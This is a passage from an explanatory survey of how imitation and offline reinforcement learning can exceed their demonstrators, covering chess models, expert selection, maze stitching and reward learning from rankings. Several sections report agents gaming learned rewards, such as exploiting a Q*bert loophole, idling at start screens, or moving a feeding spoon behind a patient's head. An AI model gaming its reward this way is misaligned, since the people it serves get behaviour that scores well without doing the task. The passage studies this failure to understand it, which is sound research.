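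This agrees with their explanation but is limited evidence for it. The comparison covers only three data sets. Positions occur that often only in the opening, early middlegame and endgame, so the measurement leaves out most of the middlegame. Entropy also does not show whether the best move gets the most votes. It is high whether players split between ten weak moves or between one good move and nine weak ones.

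Zhang and colleagues found more support for the idea in a small artificial experiment. They created five demonstrators that sorted random points into ten classes, each using its own noisy version of the correct rule. A model trained on their answers outperformed the best demonstrator when the demonstrators differed widely and the temperature was low. However, the noise was independent for each demonstrator, so the experiment did not test what happens when they share errors.

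Badanin's results make it more likely that a model of this size, working from text alone, can play much above 1500. He played his own, larger model against ChessFormer 1500 and against Chess-GPT, which is about the same size as ChessFormer and also reads games as text, but learned from players of all ratings. His model beat ChessFormer by about 363 rating points and Chess-GPT by about 166. The difference of roughly 200 points between the two smaller models suggests that better training games can make a model of this size play better, though other differences in training may account for some of it.

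Imitation may also capture less of a player's skill as that skill grows. Strong players calculate several moves ahead, and a model that moves without search may reproduce their habits but miss their calculations. Badanin tuned 14 copies of a model, each on the games of one of the world's best players, past or present. All of them scored between 1850 and 1910 on Stockfish's scale. That scale differs from the one used for human tournaments, where leading grandmasters are rated around 2800, but the shortfall is too large for the difference in scale to explain. The copy that came closest to its player's style, Hikaru Nakamura's, also lost the most strength. At this level, the errors from imperfect imitation are probably much larger than any that a vote could remove.

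### How far to trust the ratings

ChessFormer's ratings come from 300 games per model and setting, all against Stockfish, with 100 each at levels 1, 3 and 5. At these reduced levels, the engine is designed to sometimes play an inferior move. This weakened engine stands in for human opponents, but it makes different mistakes because it still searches many moves ahead and then randomly plays a worse move. A model could do well against it without doing equally well against people.

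Zhang and colleagues first had the three Stockfish levels play Maia bots on Lichess, which put them at about 1552, 1842 and 2142. They then rated ChessFormer by its results against Stockfish. ChessFormer's rating therefore depends partly on the Maia bots' ratings, which can vary by well over 100 points between formats.

*Mixture of Masters* (Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues, 2026) gives the engine's official estimates as about 1468 for level 1 and 2204 for level 5. These differ from the Lichess figures by 60 to 85 points. Both sets could be right, since they use different scales, but the differences indicate the uncertainty. Of the 13 papers on chess language models that Frisoni and colleagues surveyed, only five estimated a rating, and each used a different method.

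An error of 100 points would matter little for the version capped at 1000, which gained about 450 to 500 points, but it would halve the 200-point lead of the version capped at 1300. The comparison between temperatures is more reliable than either lead, because the same network played the same opponents and only the temperature changed.

The test's rules may also have lowered ChessFormer's ratings. The model lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts, and at near-zero temperature the five attempts would almost always be identical. Frisoni and colleagues measured the effect of illegal moves in five similar models, each tuned on one grandmaster's games, though their test allowed no second attempt. When a program restricted these models to legal moves, their average score against Stockfish's weakest level rose from 64 to 77 per cent.

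Maia's rating is a more direct test because it comes from ordinary games against humans on Lichess, the site that supplied the training games. But unlike the other case, it includes no comparison of one model at different temperatures. Together, the two cases are a good argument that models that imitate weak players can outrank them, and that voting contributes to this.

Describing this as a vote is a simplification, because nearly every chess position after about 15 moves is new and has no recorded choices to count. The model has to use similar positions to estimate what its demonstrators would have played. Zhang and colleagues found that ChessFormer's internal representations group positions partly by which side is winning, which suggests it can generalise in this way.

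They also warn that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert's reach, or that low temperature produces new abstract reasoning. Lowering the temperature makes the model play its first choice more often, but doesn't change how it ranks its moves. In training, the model learns to rank first the move the demonstrators were most likely to play.

A low-temperature model favours the moves most common among the players it learned from, so it can lose good moves as well as bad ones. If one player in ten finds a brilliant sacrifice and half prefer a safe alternative, the model will play the safe move. Frisoni and colleagues tried to avoid this loss by training a separate model on each grandmaster's games, then combining five of them with a component that selects which to use as the game develops. The combination did better against Stockfish than a single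 model trained on the grandmasters' pooled games, at every Stockfish level they tested.

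## Combining pieces that no single demonstrator put together

A vote among demonstrators discards whatever only a few of them know. A learner can still use that knowledge if the situation shows whose example to follow. It can also join the start of one demonstration to the end of another and reach a result that no demonstrator reached.

### Experts who wrote about invented facts

Abreu and colleagues built their test from a graph of facts in Wikidata, a public database. They had a language model replace the names with fictional ones, so that no model could have already been trained on the facts. The resulting graph had about 25,000 people, places and other entities, linked by 54,500 facts, such as who governs a place. They gave each simulated expert its own copy of the graph with some facts changed to be wrong. Each wrong fact named another entity of the same type, so a wrong head of government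 was still a person. A program then wrote short paragraphs from each expert's copy, and the researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on all the paragraphs together.

"A Taxonomy of Transcendence" distinguishes three ways in which the model can outperform every expert, through skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalisation. Denoising is majority voting, as in the chess models, and it explains how the model could answer over 80 per cent of questions correctly when each of 100 experts knew only 20 per cent of the facts. On a typical fact, about 20 experts agreed on the right answer, while the other 80 gave many different wrong ones.

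### Following the right expert

If the 80 had shared a misconception, the vote would have failed. Selection can still work in that case if experts write mostly about what they know. The proof that an exact imitator cannot beat its best demonstrator assumes that all demonstrators contribute equally in every situation, which specialists rarely do.

Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer answer questions, half of them about law and half about cryptography. Each is right 90 per cent of the time in their own field and 30 per cent in the other's, so each scores 60 per cent overall. If both wrote equally often about everything, an exact imitator would also score 60 per cent. But if each writes 90 per cent of the answers in their own field, the imitator's accuracy in both fields is

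0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84.

The gain doesn't require changing the sampling temperature, because the better expert's answers already dominate the data on each subject. The model only has to distinguish legal questions from cryptographic ones, without identifying who wrote each answer.

The general condition for two experts, a and b, takes a few lines. For a question x, let r_a and r_b be their chances of answering correctly, and let g_a and g_b be the shares of the recorded answers that each supplied, which add up to one. An exact imitator's chance of answering correctly is

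g_a r_a + g_b r_b = ½(r_a + r_b) + ½(g_a − g_b)(r_a − r_b).

Now average over all questions, and write R_a and R_b for the experts' average scores. The better of the two scores ½(R_a + R_b) + ½|R_a − R_b|. The imitator therefore beats both experts exactly when

E[(g_a − g_b)(r_a − r_b)] > |R_a − R_b|,

where E stands for the average over questions. In the example, the left side is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and the right side is zero.

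Abreu and colleagues state a weaker theorem, which requires only that the left side be positive. The stronger version follows from the two inequalities in their proof. A positive correlation between expertise and authorship is therefore necessary, but it guarantees success only when both experts are equally good on average. Suppose the cryptographer also answers 85 per cent of legal questions correctly, and so now averages 87.5 per cent. With the same division of labour, the imitator scores 86.75 per cent, slightly worse than the cryptographer alone, because it still copies the lawyer's occasional answers on cryptography. If each expert wrote 95 per cent of the answers in their own field, the imitator would again beat the cryptographer, scoring about 88.4 per cent.

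To test selection, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 topics and gave each expert a different level of accuracy on each. A setting, α, controlled how closely the experts kept to what they knew. At α = 1, the chance that an expert wrote down a fact equalled the expert's accuracy on that fact's topic. At α = 0.8, an expert still wrote down a fifth of the facts in topics they knew nothing about. The model's accuracy rose with α, and with enough experts it was nearly perfect, even when each expert knew only 1 per cent of all the facts.

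Selection was probably not the only mechanism. Suppose each expert knew 1 per cent of the topics perfectly and nothing else. At α = 0.8, only about 5 per cent of the statements on any fact would then be correct, so an exact imitator would beat every expert but still be wrong about 95 per cent of the time. Doing much better would require a vote among the experts' answers. The conditions favoured one, because the experts' errors were again random and the model gave its most probable answer. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well selection works when experts share misconceptions, which was the reason for studying selection.

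### Questions that no expert could answer

Selection requires at least one expert who knows the answer. The hardest test used two-step questions, such as which award a certain film's screenwriter received, where one expert knew the screenwriter and another knew the award. Each expert in this test knew a single topic and wrote nothing false. The researchers trained a larger model, with a billion parameters, on six million paragraphs and 80,000 two-step examples. Each example needed only one expert's knowledge, so the examples taught the format without giving away the test questions.

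The model answered 34 per cent of the cross-topic questions correctly, whereas always naming the most common entity of the right type would have scored 20 per cent. Varying the wording of the paragraphs raised the result to 37 per cent. Letting the model first write down the intermediate entity, here the screenwriter, raised it to over 60 per cent, because this splits a question that no demonstrator could answer into two that individual demonstrators could. The model recalled the single facts almost perfectly, so most of its failures came from combining them.

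Abreu and colleagues explain why a model might learn to combine facts. It could memorise every two-step answer separately, or store the single facts once, along with a rule for chaining them. Chaining is the simpler solution when the two-step examples outnumber the single facts by more than a fixed amount, set by the complexity of the rule. Their experiment had 80,000 two-step examples and about 54,500 single facts. Even so, the model's accuracy rose in proportion to the number of examples, without a clean switch to chaining, so the argument explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

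*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) gives stronger evidence, from a much smaller problem, that a network can go beyond its examples. Gray trained two-layer transformers, the type of network used in language models, to predict a row of cells that are each 0 or 1. A cell's next value is 1 if there is an odd number of ones among the cell and its two neighbours. These three cells can form eight patterns, and during training Gray scored the transformers on the outcomes of only seven. Guessing the omitted outcome from similar patterns must fail, because changing any single cell reverses the answer. The transformers predicted it correctly in 8 of 80 short runs, and in 47 of 60 longer runs on patterns that had failed at first.

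The model did have indirect evidence about the missing pattern. It predicted several steps ahead, so a wrong guess about the pattern worsened later predictions that were scored during training. Gray presents this as proof that such networks can learn an unseen rule, but leaves open how often they do so in large-scale language training.

### Joining two recorded routes

In *D4RL*, Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) describe the basic case. If one recording goes from A to B and another from B to C, a learner may be able to travel from A to C by joining them at B. This is called stitching, and it is a main attraction of offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed set of recorded, scored behaviour without making new attempts.

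Two recorded walks through a maze cross at a junction, X. The first goes A, B, X, C and stops there at a dead end. The second goes D, E, X, F and then reaches the exit, which scores one point. Neither walk goes from A to the exit.

The learner estimates a value for each recorded move, meaning the return that should follow if it makes that move and then acts as well as possible. For a move a in place s that leads to place s′, the rule is

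Q(s, a) = r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where r is any score earned immediately and the maximum is over the moves a′ available at s′. The factor γ makes distant points count for less, and here it is 0.9. All values start at zero, and the learner goes over the recordings repeatedly, using the values from its previous pass.

| Pass | Moves that gain a value | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | F to exit | 1 |
| 2 | X to F | 0.9 |
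| 3 | E to X, and B to X | 0.81 |
| 4 | D to E, and A to B | 0.73 |

On the third pass, the move from B to X gains value from the other recording. It earned nothing in the walk that contained it, but it leads to a junction from which someone else reached the exit. The move from X to C keeps a value of zero. A policy that always takes the most valuable move now follows the path A, B, X, F, exit.

A clone that sees only its present position would turn the wrong way at X half the time. If 19 of 20 recorded walks through X turned towards the dead end, the clone would turn the wrong way 95 per cent of the time, and lowering its temperature would raise that rate. The value of each move would stay the same, because it depends on where the move leads rather than on how many people made it.

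*Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) shows that telling the clone its destination is not enough either. Such a clone learns which actions people took on the way to places they later reached. No one who started at A later reached the exit, so the clone has no example of going from A to the exit. Unlimited recordings from the same people would not supply one. In the paper's maze tests, ten times as much data barely helped an imitating transformer, and adding layers had no effect.

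Ghugare and colleagues found that changing the training data could help instead. When the goal in one recording is close to a point in another, their method sometimes replaces that goal with a place the other recording reached later. The clone then trains on examples that pair A with the exit, although it never estimates a value. The method raised success rates by a factor of up to 2.5, but it needs a usable measure of which situations are close together, which can be hard to find when the learner's only input is images.

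### Overvaluing what nobody tried

In the small maze, the learner compared only moves that someone had made. A neural network assigns a value to every possible action, and its values for actions absent from the data are guesses. The highest of many uncertain estimates tends to be too high, as also happens when a developer chooses between policies. In offline learning the error then spreads, because the update passes the inflated value back to every earlier move.

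Suppose A lies just across a wall from a place near the exit, and the network has learned that places near the exit are valuable. It may give a high value to walking through the wall. A learner practising in the maze would try this, hit the wall and lower its estimate, but an offline learner never makes the attempt, so nothing in its data corrects the mistake.

The error can also compound. Suppose a robot stands still, so its state never changes, and a network always rates some untried action 10 per cent above the best recorded one. With γ = 0.99, each update multiplies the value of standing still by 0.99 × 1.1, or about 1.09. After 50 updates, the value is about 70 times too large. Fu and colleagues note that values can diverge like this when a standard algorithm learns only from an expert's recordings. They ran one such algorithm, soft actor-critic, offline on recordings of a half-trained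 simulated runner. On a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 100, it scored −4.3, while a plain clone scored 36.1.

This resembles simulator exploitation, but the learner exploits errors in its own value estimates and never interacts with the simulator during training. Testing the policy in the simulator reveals these errors immediately.

The usual remedy is pessimism, which means deliberately underestimating actions that the data support poorly. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, analyse a version that subtracts a penalty b at every update. In the maze's notation, the rule becomes

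Q(s, a) = r − b(s, a) + γ max Q(s′, a′).

The penalty is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of times the action was recorded. If it is 0.5 for an action recorded once, it is about 0.05 for one recorded 100 times. Suppose the action recorded once has an estimated value of 0.95 and the other has 0.80. The penalty lowers these estimates to 0.45 and 0.75, so the learner chooses the action recorded 100 times. With a suitable penalty, the estimated value of the learned policy is very unlikely to exceed its true value.

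Conservative Q-learning (CQL) has a similar effect without counting examples. During training, it lowers the values of actions that look good but are missing from the data. Other methods keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour. All these methods give up some possible improvement, since an untried action may be the best one.

### From D4RL to OGBench

Fu and colleagues released D4RL, a collection of recorded data sets and simulated tasks, so that researchers could compare such methods. In one task, AntMaze, a four-legged robot walks through a maze and earns a point only when it reaches the goal. In the smallest maze, cloning scored 65 out of 100 and CQL scored 74. In the medium maze, with recordings of walks between hand-picked places, CQL scored 61, while cloning and seven other offline methods scored 0. In the large maze, CQL scored 16. A learner that practised in the maze without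 recordings scored 0 in all three mazes, probably because it never found the goal.

Ghugare and colleagues examined the data from these mazes, which researchers had treated as tests of stitching for several years. They found that most of the start and goal pairs used for testing already occurred together within single recordings, so a learner could often succeed by following one recorded route. The comparison with cloning was also unfair, because the recorded robots had walked to many different places and the clone wasn't told which one was the goal. CQL's lead is therefore weak evidence of stitching, though it does show that having a score helps.

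*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) includes a stricter test. Its "stitch" data sets contain only short walks, each covering at most four cells of the maze, and a learner may have to join up to eight of them. For comparison, the "navigate" data sets contain long walks through the same mazes. Every method, including cloning, receives the goal as an input. HIQL was the strongest method in most of the ant mazes. It learns one set of values and uses it both to choose intermediate goals and to walk towards them. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the ant reached its goal.

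| Ant maze | Long walks: cloning | Long walks: HIQL | Short walks: cloning | Short walks: HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 29 | 96 | 45 | 94 |
| Large | 24 | 91 | 3 | 67 |
| Giant | 0 | 65 | 0 | 2 |

The large maze gives the clearest evidence of stitching. When trained on short walks, cloning almost always failed there, while HIQL usually succeeded. As of 2024, the method's limit was the giant maze, which HIQL could cross after training on long walks but not by joining many short ones. Learning values did not always help. When the ant had to reach a ball and dribble it to a goal, with separate recordings of walking and dribbling to learn from, cloning succeeded in 24 per cent of attempts and HIQL in 15.

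Park and colleagues also built a maze with teleporters that send the robot to one of three places at random, one of them a dead end. A learning method may plan a route through a lucky jump as though the jump were repeatable. Quasimetric reinforcement learning is prone to this mistake because it assumes that actions have predictable results. With a simple moving point in place of the ant, it reached 86 per cent of goals in the ordinary large maze, against 29 per cent for cloning. In the teleporter maze of the same size, it reached 4 per cent, against 25 per cent for cloning.

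Results have since improved. *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) reports the best scores on the harder stitch data sets in a comparison that includes HIQL. *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead generates a series of intermediate goals, but finds that HIQL remains stronger on some of the ant and humanoid mazes. The paper suggests this is probably because HIQL can pass values from one recorded fragment to another.

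Passing values back one step at a time becomes less reliable over long distances. A simulated humanoid may need 3,000 steps to cross the giant maze, and small errors can build up over those steps. On a large-scale version of this task, *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) reports a success rate of 0 per cent for cloning and 3 per cent for one-step updates. Estimating values from what followed in each whole recording reached 79 per cent, and the paper's own method reached 93 per cent. That method belongs to a family based on the triangle inequality, which says that the shortest route to a goal is never longer than a route through some point in between. The strong result for whole recordings suggests that this task tests how well a method handles long distances more than how well it joins short pieces.

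### Routes that never quite cross

The maze example also assumes that two recordings pass through exactly the same place. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2025) points out that this seldom happens outside small, simple problems. An ant walking on a sheet of paper often crosses its own path, but a fly in a room almost never does, and a robot with many joints is even less likely to repeat a situation exactly. When recordings don't overlap exactly, stitching depends on the network giving similar values to similar situations, which is a form of generalisation.

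One test of this used a program that moves boxes on a grid. In one task, the program was trained to move boxes between neighbouring quarters of the board, then tested on moving them to the diagonally opposite quarter. DQN, a standard algorithm that passes values backwards, did this almost perfectly with one box but never succeeded with four. One cause was again compounding error, this time in a learner that had a score. The program sometimes moved a box towards the final quarter too early, which left the boxes in an arrangement that had not appeared in training.

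In another task, the program practised moving two boxes while a third was already in place, and was then tested on moving all three. Most of the methods that learned from whole attempts, without passing values between attempts, also did well. Enlarging the network narrowed the gap between training and test more than changing the method did. This seems to conflict with Ghugare and colleagues' finding that larger networks did not help, but the larger networks here estimated values rather than imitating actions, and the program gathered 500 million steps of its own experience instead of learning from a fixed data set.

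### When learning from scores beats cloning

Kumar and colleagues prove that when the recordings come from a perfect expert and the task has no helpful structure, no offline method, even one that uses a score, can improve on cloning by more than a minor factor, because both fail in situations that the expert never visited. Kumar and colleagues also identify several conditions that favour offline reinforcement learning.

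A learner with a score has an advantage over a clone when only a few moments in the task are critical. A robot reaching for an object can approach it in many ways but must close its gripper precisely. The score lets the learner use any adequate approach, while a clone learns to reproduce the expert's exact choices everywhere. This advantage disappears when every step is critical, as along a cliff edge. The learner with a score also has an advantage when starting positions change between recording and testing.

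The largest gains came from imperfect data. In three simulated tasks with a robot arm, Kumar and colleagues compared CQL with a policy cloned from recordings of a scripted expert. They trained CQL either on the same recordings or on an equal number from a noisier expert that often failed. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Task | Clone, expert data | CQL, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
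|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer and grasp an object | 33.2 | 51.9 | 92.4 |
| Close one drawer, open another and grasp | 17.4 | 49.7 | 90.3 |
| Move an obstacle, open a drawer and grasp | 14.5 | 23.5 | 85.7 |

Worse demonstrations produced a much better policy because the noisy recordings covered more situations, including what happens after a slip, and the score showed which actions led to success. The flight researchers had found something similar when they added turbulence so that pilots would have to make corrections. The advantage should also grow with the length of the task. In the paper's theory, a clone's worst-case shortfall grows in proportion to that length, while a pessimistic learner's, given suitably noisy data, grows only with its square root.

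Offline reinforcement learning was also harder to get working. With its standard settings, CQL often did no better than cloning. In a medium ant maze with expert recordings, CQL scored 21 per cent and cloning scored 53. Careful tuning raised CQL only to 56, about level with cloning. In a large maze, cloning scored 5 per cent and CQL scored zero, even after tuning. Cloning also did slightly better when a simulated hand learned to open a door from human demonstrations.

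Kumar and colleagues tuned CQL using the recordings alone. Fu and colleagues criticise earlier studies for choosing settings by repeated trials in the simulator. Someone with only recordings of a real process could not run these trials, and they make the results look better than they would be in practice. Fu and colleagues' own benchmark still uses simulators for the final test. The alternatives were to run every new policy on a real system or to estimate its performance from old records, and they considered such estimates too unreliable. In a 2017 competition on placing advertisements, the estimates were so noisy, despite an exceptionally large data set, that the best entries were statistically indistinguishable from the baseline.

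## Atari and robot agents that infer a score from ranked demonstrations

Offline reinforcement learning needs recordings with scores. Many tasks have no usable score, but a person can still say which of two attempts went better. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduces T-REX, a method that turns such rankings into a score. A network learns to assign a number of points, called a reward, to each moment of the task so that better-ranked recordings receive higher totals. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy to maximise this reward.

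### Learning a reward from comparisons

The network trains on pairs of short clips, one from a worse demonstration (A) and one from a better one (B). If R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards it gives them, its estimated probability that B is better is

P = e^R(B) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)),

and the loss is −ln P. Suppose the network wrongly gives A 1.5 points and B 0.5. Then P is 27 per cent and the loss is 1.31. If training swaps the two totals, P rises to 73 per cent and the loss falls to 0.31. Twelve demonstrations form only 66 pairs, but cutting them into clips gives thousands of training examples.

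A reward learned from demonstrations ranked from bad to mediocre can also score behaviour better than any of them. Suppose three recordings show a robot covering 1, 2 and 3 metres in the same time. A reward of one point per metre ranks them correctly, and it would give 10 points to a 10-metre run that nobody has recorded. If reinforcement learning finds a way to run that far, the policy outperforms every demonstration.

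However, other rewards fit the same ranking. One that deducts a point for every metre away from 3 metres scores the recordings −2, −1 and 0, which also puts them in the right order, but it gives the best demonstration the highest possible score. Earlier methods of inferring a reward from demonstrations (inverse reinforcement learning) tend to find such rewards because they assume the demonstrator was close to optimal. T-REX drops that assumption and relies on the network to continue the trend beyond the best demonstration.

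### Results in games and simulated robots

For each of eight Atari games, the researchers recorded 12 playthroughs by a reinforcement learner at successive stages of its training. They ranked the recordings by their true scores, but hid the score and remaining lives from the reward network. In a second test, paid online workers watched the same recordings in pairs and ranked them.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, workers' ranking |
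|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games when given the true ranking, and in five when given the workers' rankings, which were right on 59 to 88 per cent of pairs. The researchers trained three policies per game and reported only the best, so these scores are somewhat inflated.

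The largest gain, in Q*bert, is also the weakest evidence for extrapolation, because the learned reward predicted true scores poorly. The policy found a repeatable way to earn points by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration had shown. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games without a clear winner. T-REX scored 0 in Hero, which combines a maze with several objectives. When it learned from novice human players, it beat the best novice recording in three of five games but failed in those similar to Hero, scoring 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, where the best novice score was 2,600.

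The researchers also tested three simulated robots, using demonstration sets of different quality. T-REX travelled further than the best demonstration in seven of eight combinations of robot and set. It learned a faster crawl from recordings of a two-legged runner that mostly crawled, covering 46.9 units of distance against 12.5 for the best recording. A learner given the true reward reached 199, so the demonstrations left plenty of room for improvement. The exception was a four-legged robot, which covered 7.3 units against 54.6 for the best demonstration.

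### Ranking by added noise

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduced D-REX, a method that doesn't need anyone to rank the recordings. D-REX first clones the demonstrator, then runs the clone with increasing amounts of noise. In Atari games, it replaces 2, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the clone's actions with random ones. It ranks the noisier runs lower and learns a reward from the ranked runs, as T-REX does.

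This requires the clone to be clearly better than random play, and its performance to fall as noise increases. Both held approximately in the nine tasks tested. But Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, found that performance follows an S-shaped curve that differs between tasks. D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels, so given three runs, its loss puts the middle run's inferred total score halfway between the other two, whether that run had 1 per cent noise or 50 per cent. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) adds that performance may not fall steadily in more complex tasks.

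D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, again counting only the best of three training runs. The researchers also trained a policy whose only reward was one point for every time step it survived.

| Game | Best demonstration | D-REX | One point per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 248 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
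| Q*bert | 850 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 624 |

Agents trained on the survival reward, which contained no information from the demonstrations, still beat the best demonstration in three of the seven games. D-REX's lead over these agents is therefore a better measure of what it learned from the demonstrations than its lead over the demonstrations themselves. The evidence that it learned from them is clearest in Enduro and Seaquest, where a player can survive indefinitely by doing nothing. But some D-REX agents stayed at a game's start screen collecting small rewards until the researchers added recordings of doing nothing to the bottom of the ranking. In Q*bert, D-REX exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points.

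Brown and colleagues also prove a condition that guarantees a policy will beat the average demonstration:

J(best policy) − J(demonstrations) > d + 2e/(1 − γ).

Here J is the true expected return, γ is the discount factor used earlier in the maze example, and e is the largest error in the learned reward in any situation. The term d measures how far the trained policy's behaviour is from the best policy's. With γ = 0.99 and e = 0.01, the last term is 2, so the demonstrations must fall short of the best possible return by more than 2 + d. Poor demonstrations make this condition easier to satisfy. However, e includes errors in situations that no demonstration reached, and ranking the demonstrations cannot reveal those errors.

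### When the learned score rises and the true one falls

A learned reward can track something that merely accompanies progress. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this in three simulated robot tasks in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They added varying amounts of noise to an expert policy and trained reward networks on 52,326 correctly labelled comparisons between the resulting runs. The table shows, in per cent, how often each network chose the better of two new runs, and the success rate of policies trained on the learned or the true reward.

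| Task | Correct comparisons | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6 | 10.0 | 82.7 |
| Feed a patient | 97.6 | 60.3 | 99.0 |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8 | 1.3 | 97.0 |

Tien and colleagues call this reward misidentification, meaning that the reward passes tests on new comparisons but produces a poor policy when optimised. In all three tasks, the learned reward rated the poor policy above the successful one, so reinforcement learning had optimised that reward successfully.

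In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached from in front of the patient. Results were therefore better when the spoon was less far in front of the mouth, and the network learned to reward any movement towards the back of the head. Suppose the reward is minus the spoon's position in centimetres, with positions in front of the mouth positive and those behind it negative. A spoon 10 centimetres in front earns −10 and a spoon at the mouth earns 0, which is correct. But a spoon 20 centimetres behind the mouth earns +20, so the policy moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. In the reaching task, fast movement was slightly more common in good states, and the policy folded the arm and spun it.

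T-REX's successes rely on continuing a trend in the same way. This works for a running robot, whose true score keeps rising with speed, but can fail in feeding, where the true score peaks at the mouth. Tien and colleagues found that the learned reward for the two-legged runner was roughly correct given enough comparisons, which they attribute to the true reward being simple and depending almost entirely on forward speed. Success on such robots is therefore weak evidence that the method will work on tasks with more complicated goals.

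A correct reward does not remove the problem entirely. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites the game CoinRun, in which the coin was always on the right, so agents could learn to run right rather than to get the coin.

### Correcting a learned reward

Raising the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 increased success at feeding from 6 to 60 per cent, but success at scratching reached only 1 per cent. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as the speed of the joints, greatly improved reaching. It did not help with feeding, where the misleading input was the spoon's position, which the task requires. For scratching, the researchers had to add an input that directly indicated whether the robot had scratched the itch. Changes like these require someone who already knows what matters in the task.

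Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the policy for leaving the situations covered by the comparisons, but performance got worse because the policy exploited errors in the penalty too. In another test, they repeatedly ranked the policy's latest attempts and retrained the reward, but the policy still performed poorly after 50 rounds.

Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, had more success by sampling many reward functions that fitted the ranking and checking how a policy scored under each. In Beam Rider, a policy that did nothing had a true score of zero but an average predicted return of 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best of four partly trained policies. However, the fifth percentile of its predicted returns was −1,557, compared with 31.5 for the other policy, so a cautious developer who looked at that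 figure would have rejected the do-nothing policy.

Such caution can also reject good policies. In Breakout, the fifth percentile was −370 for a policy that actually scored 401, far above the best demonstration's 32. It was 1.0 for a policy that never released the ball. The good policy looked risky because it reached parts of the game that no demonstration had covered. When the researchers added one run of each policy to the ranking, the fifth percentile rose to 289 for the good policy and fell to −13.5 for the other. Two well-chosen comparisons were enough here, perhaps because they addressed the exact behaviour in doubt.

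### Adding a reward for novelty

In *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025) train a policy without ranking demonstrations. Their method, ILDE, rewards the policy for behaving like the demonstrator and adds two exploration bonuses, one for reaching situations that a model trained on the demonstrations predicts badly and one for reaching situations unlike those the policy has recently visited.

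For each of six Atari games, ILDE received a tenth of a recording of a reinforcement learner trained on the true score. The recording ended when the learner first lost a life. ILDE's average score over ten training runs beat this expert's average in all six games, and the ratio between them had a mean of 5.33. Beating the expert's average is easier than beating the best recording, though averaging all the runs is fairer than reporting the best of three. Q*bert again had the largest ratio, 11.3, and without it the mean would be 4.1. ILDE's lead in StarGunner was uncertain, because it averaged 25,361 against the expert's 22,495, with a standard deviation of 38,557 between runs.

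Most of the gain came from exploration. Agents trained on the imitation reward alone reached 0.37 times the expert's score, while those trained on only the two exploration bonuses reached 4.71 times. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that ILDE depends on tasks where seeking novelty also raises the true score. Many Atari games are probably like this, because a player who makes progress sees new screens and one who dies returns to familiar ones. On simulated robots, the improvements over other methods were smaller, and on a walking task ILDE scored 998 against 997 for a method that used only curiosity.

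### Tests on real robots

The T-REX, D-REX and ILDE policies were tested only in the simulators they were trained in. For Atari, the game itself is the task, so a high score is a real result, although it may depend on a loophole or a flaw in the emulator. For the simulated robots, it is unknown whether the faster gaits would work on hardware.

Chen and colleagues tested their successor to D-REX on a physical robot arm. They guided the arm through five mediocre topspin strokes in table tennis, and the learned policy returned the ball 32 per cent faster and, by their estimate, with 40 per cent more topspin. These figures cover only successful strokes, and one stroke in four failed. The result shows that a policy can exceed its demonstrations on real hardware, but it does not show that the policy would win more points.

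Errors in a learned reward also matter on real robots. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a robot practised putting a lid on a pot while an image-interpreting model judged its success. The model often classified failed attempts as successes, and the resulting policy performed much worse than one trained with a hand-written success check. Using demonstrations to improve the model's instructions eliminated the difference. *Robometer* (2026) uses comparisons on a much larger scale to train a general reward model on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. Real robots learned better with it than with other reward models, including from failed or clumsy attempts.

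## Go and mathematical proof, where the training environment is the real task

The rules of Go fit into a short program and also determine the winner, so a program that plays Go on a computer is playing the real game. There is no friction or motor delay for a simulator to get wrong, and nobody has to infer a score from demonstrations. A proof checker provides a similar environment for mathematics. If it accepts a proof, the theorem holds, provided the formal statement matches what its author meant.

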